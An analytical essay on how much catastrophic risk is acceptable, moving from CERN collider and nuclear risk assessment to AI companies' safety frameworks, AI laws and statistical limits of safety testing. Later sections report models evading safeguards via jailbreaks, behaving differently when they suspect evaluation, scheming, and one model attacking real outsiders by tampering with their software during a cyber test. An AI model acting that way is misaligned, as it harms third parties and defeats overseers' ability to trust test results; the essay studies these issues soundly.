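Some people feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would create a tiny black hole that could swallow the Earth. A 2008 analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this danger. Several theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would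 grow too slowly to matter, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers cases in which the one before it fails, but they still thought it insufficient. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the risk from flaws must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

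This is the weakest part of their case, because a mistake in a safety report is not evidence that the Earth will be swallowed. For that to happen, the laws of physics would have to differ from present theory in several particular ways and leave no trace in the stars. A physicist could reasonably put the chance far below 0.15 percent, but that would be a judgment about unknown physics that no calculation in the report could confirm.

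CERN's public statements expressed no such doubts. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 1 in 10 to the power 40. Nobody could justify that much confidence in an argument's soundness, so the figure is of little use in deciding whether to run the collider. CERN's chief scientific officer called the collider "perfectly safe" and said that nature had already run the equivalent of about 100,000 such experimental programmes on Earth. Taken alone, 100,000 safe runs would be consistent with a risk of 1 in 100,000, or about 65,000 expected deaths, so the case for safety had to rest mainly on the evidence from stars and the theoretical arguments.

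According to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the panel that reviewed the safety case for CERN's governing council had five members, all physicists. Ord and colleagues wanted a broader group, as did Kent, who also wanted people with no stake in the experiment. Both colliders then ran for years without disaster, but a one-in-a-million risk would almost certainly have had the same result, so their record does not settle the argument.

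### Margins, layers and lists of weaknesses

Defenders of risk assessment do not claim their models are complete. When analysts know they have left something out, the NRC lets them use a bounding estimate, a deliberately pessimistic figure, to show that the omission would not matter. For example, an owner with no model of earthquake fires could assume that every strong earthquake starts one. This method cannot account for causes that nobody has recognized. A bounding estimate also needs a sound argument behind it. Before 2011, some models of the sea off Fukushima limited earthquakes to about the largest on record, and that limit was too low.

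For unrecognized causes, the NRC relies on other methods, such as safety margins. A wall built for twice the expected load may survive a load nobody predicted or a weakness nobody noticed. Westinghouse's thick steel provides this kind of margin against the corrosion Gundersen raised, because it gives inspectors more time to find it. Margins are less useful against other kinds of failure, such as software faults. Ma's reply also still applies, because engineers cannot be sure that a margin is large until they understand what it protects against.

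Layers of protection, such as containment and portable pumps, are the best answer to completeness uncertainty, because they can work whatever started the accident. If causes that nobody has listed would melt a core once in 10,000 years, and the containment would hold nine times out of ten, those causes would lead to a large release only once in 100,000 years. The protection is weaker if one cause can defeat several layers, as the tsunami did at Fukushima, or if an attacker sets out to defeat them all.

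A collider has no such layers, because nothing could contain a growing strangelet. Its safety depends entirely on the argument that the disaster cannot happen, so no other safeguard reduces the risk if that argument is flawed. If a risk estimate for a reactor is wrong, the owner may lose the reactor while the containment still protects the public.

Apostolakis offers a different defence, that the main purpose of a risk assessment is to find out how a system can fail. Engineers had identified 313 ways in which the space shuttle's auxiliary power units could go wrong, and put 106 of them on a critical list. A risk assessment then found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99 percent of the chance of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those were not on the critical list. At an incinerator for chemical weapons in Tooele, Utah, an assessment showed that vapour could build up in an airlock and ignite,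 so engineers added a vent before the plant opened.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the exercise is useless because its numbers are uncertain. Apostolakis adds that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone tries to measure it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that people who have to choose must use rough and disputed probabilities, because they have nothing better.

Ranking weaknesses correctly with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does not help to justify a cutoff. If an error makes every estimate ten times too low, the ranking stays the same and engineers still repair the right weaknesses first, but hazards that should have stayed in the analysis will fall below the cutoff. A cutoff requires a measurement of absolute risk, and Downer and Ramana report that leading specialists privately regard PRA as a way to compare designs rather than to make that measurement.

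Apostolakis also defends the numbers themselves. Critics often cite old studies that put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000 flights, although two of the first 113 flights ended in disaster. He replies that an early quantitative assessment gave a range from 1 in 230 to 1 in 76. The chance of two or more losses in 113 flights is about 44 percent if the risk per flight is 1 in 76, about 9 percent if it is 1 in 230, and about one in 1.6 million if it is 1 in 100,000. The early assessment did well, but it was estimating a risk of around 1 percent per flight, which a hundred flights can test. Apostolakis himself says that experienced analysts become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower.

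His last defence is that responsible organizations never decide on the numbers alone, because the traditional requirements for margins and back-ups remain "largely intact". This was a strong point when regulators used risk assessment mainly to add safeguards. But he also describes a later stage, which the NRC entered in 1998, when regulators use the same estimates to relax requirements that seem to contribute little to safety. Leaving an accident out of an estimate does no harm if the estimate only prompts an owner to add a vent, but if a regulator uses the estimate to remove a back-up, the plant may lose the layer that would have stopped that accident.

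## How much catastrophic risk do AI companies and AI rules accept?

Nuclear regulators publish target accident frequencies, even when nobody can confirm that a plant meets them. Companies that build the most advanced AI do not publish a comparable figure for catastrophes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with US aviation, which has a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. AI companies rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger specified safeguards. Many also use marginal risk, which is how much a given model changes the risk compared with some baseline.

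Both appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. Twelve companies have published one since promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

### What a capability threshold measures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or if it could do all the laboratory work without a human when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

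Testers can check a model's capabilities before its release, but nobody can count future attacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tested a forthcoming model called Astra in August 2026 and concluded within days that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI could reach that conclusion without estimating how often a disaster would follow.

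But ability is only one part of risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that estimate four quantities. In simplified form:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 groups each try one attack a year, each attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 5,000 people. The attacks would kill an average of 50 people a year. If the number of groups rises to 1,000, the average rises to 500, even though the model is no more capable.

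Few companies watch for such changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Ten scored 10 percent or less for tracking outside factors, such as attackers' skills. Most also defined their thresholds in vague terms such as "meaningful uplift", which leaves the company to decide what is meaningful.

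A company can also change a precise threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. In July 2025, the company had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

### How a moving baseline lets risk rise

The marginal-risk approach has a precedent in European transport regulation, where a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This works if the existing system is acceptably safe and the baseline stays fixed. But Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

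Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year without AI, and a company will release any model that adds no more than 0.3 percentage points. Each new model adds 0.2 points. If the company compares each model only with its last one, it can release five in a row and raise the yearly chance to 2 percent. Ziosi and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. If the company instead compares every model with the world before AI, it can't release the second, because that would bring the total increase to 0.4 points.

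OpenAI partly avoids the problem by measuring help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline that can change, because it lets the company consider what other public models can do when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

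Every company's marginal risk can be zero at the same time. Suppose five companies have models that could each help a terrorist equally well, and access to any one of them raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1 percent to 3 percent. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another, so each company can correctly say that its own marginal risk is zero, even though together they have tripled the risk.

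Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, promised more than its current one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

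This argument makes the risk that Anthropic accepts depend partly on its least careful competitors, though a pause by one company might well achieve little. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve the risk report, which must also describe the risk in absolute terms. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, because the argument about competitors would not apply then.

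### Which scenarios the companies leave out

AI companies also screen risks before they assess them. OpenAI sets capability thresholds only for risks that pass five tests:

1. "Plausible": someone can identify how AI would lead to severe harm.
2. "Measurable": tests of the model's abilities can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. "Severe": the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
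4. "Net new": nobody could cause the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. "Instantaneous or irremediable": people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has four similar tests. It has no separate "measurable" test, but it counts a risk as plausible only if Meta can define "one or more simulatable threat scenarios". The table shows what each company leaves outside its main thresholds.

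| Company | Basis for including a risk | Left outside the main thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The five tests above | Nuclear and radiological weapons; AI that copies itself and resists shutdown, hides its abilities or undermines safeguards; mass manipulation |
| Meta | "Plausible", "catastrophic", "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable" | Harms that "unfold gradually" or that people can partly repair |
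| Google DeepMind | The "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm | Minor paths, and any that nobody foresaw |
| Anthropic | No fixed tests; each risk report must explain how the company chose its threats | No separate thresholds for cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or mass manipulation |

A company may still act on a risk that it leaves outside its thresholds. OpenAI studies most of the risks in its row as "Research Categories", and some of them trigger extra safeguards. Mass manipulation is an exception, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treats it as a critical risk. Google DeepMind, however, still has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

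Nuclear analysts usually exclude a hazard after finding that it is rare or harmless, but an AI company may exclude one because nobody can measure it, which is no evidence that it is rare. Stelling and colleagues quote the AI company Cohere, which excluded the risks of AI that acts or replicates by itself partly because studies of them were "limited in their methodological maturity". The blogger thezvi similarly complains in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

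The companies can fairly reply that a framework covering every imaginable disaster would give engineers nothing to test. But it is a problem when a company treats a risk it has not examined as acceptable. A Google DeepMind model that reaches none of the thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for development and release. Other agencies similarly turned FDA's one-in-a-million screening cutoff into a standard of acceptable risk.

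Meta treats some unmeasurable risks more cautiously. A model reaches its "critical" level if it introduces a new catastrophic risk that the company cannot reduce for the planned release and whose likelihood or severity it cannot "adequately characterize or bound". For loss of control, Meta looks for the failure of two safeguards, the ability to evaluate an AI before release and the ability to monitor it in use, rather than trying to list every possible disaster. It assumes that if humans lost control, catastrophic harm would eventually follow. This resembles the layers of protection in a nuclear plant, which can work whatever started the accident. But the rule for new risks depends on somebody noticing them, and Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies at 10 percent or less on their plans to find unidentified kinds of risk.

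### How likely may a catastrophe be?

No company in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues stated what probability of catastrophe it would accept. For setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22 percent, OpenAI 16 percent and xAI 13 percent, while all the others scored below 10 percent. Meta did best because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area, which limits their severity but not their likelihood. Almost none of the companies had asked outsiders or the public how much risk to accept.

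These scores come from SaferAI, a group that wants companies to adopt the methods of aviation and nuclear power. They measure what companies have written down, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have revised their frameworks since the assessment, but the new versions still use words where a nuclear regulator would use a frequency. Meta will continue to develop a model at its critical level only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Anthropic thinks developers should make a "strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage leading to "substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe.

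Defining severe harm without setting a probability does not limit risk. Under OpenAI's definition, an attack that kills 5,000 people counts as severe whether its yearly chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. On average, that is 50 deaths a year at the higher chance and one death every 200,000 years at the lower. If a limit on societal risk allowed a ten-death accident once in a million years and tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, it would allow a 5,000-death attack only once in 500 million years.

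Companies also tend to judge each kind of risk separately. If a company accepted a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from biological weapons, the same from cyberattacks and the same from loss of control, the total would be about 3 in 1,000 a year. Ziosi and colleagues found that safety frameworks often have no explicit method for deciding whether such a total is acceptable. Anthropic now promises to include an overall assessment in its risk reports and to explain why the benefits justify the risks.

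### What the laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice published in 2025. Signatories must look for systemic risks themselves, and must always assess four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory therefore cannot screen out manipulation as OpenAI's framework does. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet the code and California's law, but said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

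The code also requires companies to set acceptance criteria in advance. For the four named risks, these are normally measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. Companies may add estimates of risk. They must allow a safety margin for abilities that improve after testing, tests that miss something and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave this margin out.

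A company may express its estimate as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or as "moderate" or "critical". The code does not set a maximum acceptable probability. It requires companies to choose a standard and explain it, which is more than most had done before. But two companies could comply while accepting very different risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The law does not put a number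 on "material", so one developer could read it as 1 in 100 and another as 1 in a million.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a legal advantage if their frameworks are vague, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable" than a promise to keep it below a specific figure.

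The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, defined "critical harm" slightly differently, as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by an AI that would be a crime if a human did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

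The table compares how bad an event must be to count under different definitions.

| Source | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| California law | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York bill, as first passed | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| xAI's 2025 framework, for misuse | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion |
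| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, for new biological or chemical weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No figure |

An attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many lesser harms.

### Proposals for a number

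Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed combining numerical risk limits with the capability thresholds that companies already use. A company would first set the highest probability it would accept for a given level of harm, and use that limit to choose its capability thresholds. It would base its everyday decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

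For example, a company might allow at most a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If it expected 100 groups to each try once a year, each attempt could have no more than a 1 in 10 million chance of success. The company would then ask what abilities a model would need to raise a group's chances above that level, and set its threshold below that point to leave a margin. The number of groups and their chances would be rough guesses, but outsiders could see and dispute them, which they cannot do with a phrase like "meaningful uplift".

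A nuclear operator must show by analysis that a meltdown is rare enough before the regulator lets the plant run. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI developers should have to do the same for loss of control. Because extinction would be far worse than a meltdown, he wants a much lower limit for AI and has suggested around one in 100 million a year.

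Over a century, Russell's figure of one in 100 million a year would add up to about one in a million. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5 percent, which is 50,000 times as high. Yet even Russell's figure is lenient by some standards. With 8 billion people alive, it means 80 expected deaths a year. A limit that tightened in proportion to the number of deaths would be 8 million times lower.

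The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a very powerful AI. He named it after Arthur Compton, a leader of the US atomic bomb project, whose colleagues had checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Compton later recalled a limit for this risk, which some accounts give as three in a million and others as one in three million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the first limit means 6,900 expected deaths and the second about 770.

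Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a step towards such a calculation in 2025. They had weaker AI models try to oversee stronger ones in four kinds of game, and rated both sides on the scale used for chess players. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead, oversight succeeded between 9 and 52 percent of the time, depending on the game. Tegmark put the Compton constant for a race to build human-level AI above 90 percent. The games are useful evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap grows, but they cannot support his estimate by themselves, because it also depends on how fast AI improves, what AI systems would try to do and whether the race continues.

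Surveys reveal more about the risk people expect than the risk they would accept. The researchers who gave a median of 5 percent were making a forecast, and some of them may consider that far too high. In an October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. The poll was published by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns against a race to superintelligence. "Proven safe" suggests a very low tolerance, but people who choose that answer might still accept a small risk if the question mentioned cures for diseases. Ziosi and colleagues note proposals to involve the public in setting limits, for instance through panels that represent different groups.

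### The case against a number

Many of the objections concern what a number would hide. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a precise score can make an uncertain estimate look more exact than it is. There is no record of past losses of control from which to estimate a rate, and Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to make informed judgments without earlier data. Some harms, such as discrimination or a loss of public trust, are hard to measure in deaths or dollars, and a company might neglect them because they are left out of the total.

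A fixed limit also gives a company a reason to adjust its estimate, as the contractor at the Los Alamos waste store did with a calculation that had only four inputs. An AI company would have far more assumptions to choose from and much more money at stake.

These are good reasons not to let one estimate decide whether a company releases a model, but weaker reasons not to state a limit at all. A company that calls a risk "acceptable" has still accepted some probability of disaster, and the word hides the uncertainty as much as a falsely precise number would. Stelling and colleagues point out that a stated tolerance would also let outsiders see when a company weakens its standards. A company that stated a limit might still be unable to show that it had met it.

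A risk limit would not be much use if each company chose its own, because the company gains from a release while the whole public bears the risk. In US aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures and the manufacturer has to meet it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung concluded that regulators should ultimately set the limits for AI too.

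## Could an AI catastrophe scenario be shown to fall below a cutoff?

Suppose a regulator let AI companies ignore any catastrophe with less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. A company would have to show that a particular scenario fell below that cutoff. In one scenario that several safety frameworks cover, a person with basic technical training uses an AI model to make a known biological weapon and kills thousands of people. The evidence available in late 2026 is not enough to show that this scenario falls below the cutoff, and more testing alone probably would not change that.

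### Building the argument

The attack requires five things to happen:

1. Someone with basic training decides to make a weapon and turns to an AI model.
2. The person gets past the model's safeguards.
3. The model gives enough help for a workable plan.
4. The person obtains the materials and finishes the laboratory work before anyone intervenes.
5. The weapon works well enough to kill thousands.

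People do try to misuse models in this way. ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the company stopped research that could have led to biological weapons, though nobody can count the attempts it missed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, the case studies behind the ABC7 story involved scientific researchers, so they are weak evidence about novices.

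The UK government reported in December 2025 that the safeguards on every system its AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested could still be bypassed in some way. But safeguards had improved. The time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between earlier and later generations of models.

The trade association techUK, summarizing the same AISI research, describes models whose knowledge of chemistry and biology goes well beyond PhD level. That knowledge may not be enough for a novice to complete delicate laboratory work. The best evidence would come from trials in which novices attempt harmless versions of the work, some with AI and some without. But if 100 novices tried and none succeeded, their true success rate could still be about 3 percent.

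An AI company knows even less about the last two steps, which depend on suppliers, police, skill and luck. Few biological attacks have occurred, so analysts have to ask experts for estimates. The numbers in this table are invented, but someone could defend each of them.

| Step | Favourable guess | Middle guess | Unfavourable guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try each year | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
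| Chance of getting past safeguards | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that the model helps enough | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance of finishing the weapon | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that it kills thousands | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Attacks per year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |

The highest total is a million times the lowest, and the cutoff lies between them. Starting from the middle column, the company would have to defend the favourable guesses for both the number of attackers and the safeguards just to bring the total down to one in a million.

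Jackson and colleagues describe three sources for such numbers, each with weaknesses. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but not how often someone would use it to do harm. Incident records rarely include whether the attacker used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, analysts will also find it harder to identify attackers who didn't use it, and so will lose their baseline for comparison. Expert judgment is slow to collect and prone to bias. In one method, experts, or language models in their place, convert a model's test scores into a chance of success at each step. Analysts then run many random simulations to estimate a range for the yearly damage.

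Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also assumes that success at one step does not make success at the next more likely. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume this, though it is rarely justified. With five steps there are ten pairs that might be linked, and with ten there are 45.

Multiplying the average chance of passing each step can greatly understate the chance of passing them all. Suppose a tenth of the people who try are skilled and have an even chance at each of three steps, while the rest have a 1 in 100 chance at each. The average chance at each step is 5.9 percent, which multiplied across three steps gives about 1 in 4,900. The true chance that a random person passes all three is about 1 in 80, because most people who pass the first step are skilled and have an even chance at each of the others.

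### Counting trials without a disaster

A company might try to avoid these guesses by running the model many times and counting disasters. If it sees none in n independent, representative trials, then with 95 percent confidence:

failure rate per trial ≤ about 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because, at a failure rate of 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

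Companies can run more than a hundred million trials. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes 133 million exchanges over eleven months on the platforms where people rate and test Anthropic's models. But a rate per trial is different from a rate per year. If people give AI a trillion tasks a year, one catastrophe in a million years is one in 10^18 tasks.

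| Clean trials | Highest failure rate per task | Catastrophes this would allow at a trillion tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 million a year |
| 133 million | 1 in 44 million | About 23,000 a year |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 333 billion | 3 a year |
| 3 × 10^18 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in a million years |

Testing whether the risk falls below the cutoff in the last row would take as much use as the whole world generates in 3 million years. Experience after release would not settle it either, because a full year without a catastrophe shows only that the rate is below about three a year.

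Testers can instead look for more common warning signs, which a small test may be enough to find. AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Forty-three runs are plenty to find a fault that occurs in about a fifth of runs. But if the fault had not appeared in any of the 43, its true rate could still have been about 7 percent.

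### Why trials may not represent real use

Random trials can underestimate the risk from attackers, because attackers adapt. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets a model to drop its safeguards. Three million random prompts would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including one. But a determined attacker searches for weaknesses instead of typing at random, and once anyone posts a prompt that works, every other attacker can use it.

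The contractor exchanges show how hard it is to generalize from one group of users. About 50,000 people had access while Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off. The company later had a model search everything they had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety exercises. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the search missed nothing, the share of such people who would seriously misuse a model is at most about 6 in 100,000. At that rate, 100 million users could still include 6,000 who would, and someone seeking a weapon may be unlike a typical contractor.

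Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and only the other 4 percent of trials give evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Three million trials without a failure would then count as 120,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 40,000.

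A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act differently. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audits, the share of transcripts in which signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a particular choice. That share was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Excluding those transcripts would weaken the limit by less than a factor of two. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

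A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident, in which the model had tried to attack outsiders by tampering with software they relied on. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. That is sensible, but it helps only when the model behaves badly, and good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is still hard to interpret.

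### Showing that a model lacks the ability

The strongest argument, that the model cannot give a novice meaningful help, avoids most of these problems because it then hardly matters how many people try or how easily they get past the safeguards. To support it, developers list the ways the model could help and choose test tasks that are easier than the real ones. They then try hard to make the model succeed, with good tools, extra training and no safeguards. If it still fails the easier tasks, it should fail the real ones too.

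A nuclear designer can sometimes show that an accident is physically impossible. For example, the zirconium in a reactor core can produce only a limited amount of hydrogen, whatever the operators do. A test showing that an AI model can't do a task applies only to that version of the model and to the tools and methods the testers used. Better tools can enable the same model to do the task, and techUK notes that models with search or the ability to run code are becoming more useful for biological design.

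Later models can also undo a finding that a scenario falls below the cutoff. Anthropic judged in its first *Risk Report* (February 2026) that its best model could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, the company thought its models might significantly help the people it was worried about. It had also changed its threshold for new weapons from AI that could "significantly help" such people to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and it said its models had not reached the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a model can now give significant help and still be below the threshold.

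Even a current inability argument meets the cutoff only if the tests are very reliable. With the middle guesses in the first table, a model that was certain to help enough would lead to an average of 0.002 attacks a year. To bring that average below one in a million a year, the company would have to be more than 99.95 percent sure that its tests had not missed the ability. That much confidence would be hard to justify if the model could recognize the tests and deliberately do badly.

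### Numbers or arguments?

Jackson and colleagues still want quantitative models. They argue that modeling the whole route from ability to harm lets people compare risks, see which safeguards help most and set measurable limits. Building a model is useful even before anyone fills in the numbers, because it reveals assumptions and missing evidence. These are good reasons to build the models. A company could use one to find the weakest step in the attack even if its estimate of the total risk might be off by more than a factor of a thousand, but it could not use such an uncertain estimate to justify a cutoff.

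Some safety engineers would put more weight on the argument than on the number. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They object that AI safety cases often amount to a report that the developer tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

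For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they sketch a series of steps. Developers first ask whether they can keep dangerous information out of the training data. They cannot remove all of it from so much data, so they train the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because that is imperfect, they add training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. Someone responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains.

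This explains a company's decisions better than a bare probability would. But all three safeguards depend on training the same model, so one jailbreak might defeat the last two together. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. One percent is still 10,000 times one in a million, though perhaps very few cases of scheming would lead to a catastrophe.

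Feakins and colleagues also object that if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, multiplying probability by severity makes even a negligible chance of it an infinite risk. They suggest using ALARP to avoid this, since it lets a developer stop when further safeguards would cost grossly more than they gain. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth any price, so no safeguard could be grossly disproportionate. ALARP works only if the harm is finite, and it then requires an estimate of how much a safeguard reduces the probability. A safeguard that reduces the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives a year on average, worth £16 million a year at £2 million a life. If it reduces the chance by one in a trillion, it is worth £16,000 a year.

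### Do expert forecasts rule out a cutoff?

Some people think a cutoff could not exclude an AI catastrophe because experts already put the risk far above it. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5 percent, but estimates varied widely. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

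The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced lower figures. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Both exercises predate the models of 2026, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

More recent scenarios give much higher figures. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the 18 months from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The group put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if companies go at full speed, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan also tries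 25 percent for the full-speed case, and treats all of these figures as illustrative inputs, not estimates.

The table spreads each figure evenly over its period. The researcher survey had no end date, so the table assumes 100 years.

| Source of figure | Total chance | Period | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 2022 to 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI experts in the tournament, median | 3% | 2022 to 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
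| AI researchers, median | 5% | 100 years assumed | 1 in 2,000 |
| Gan's lower case | 25% | 18 months | 17% |
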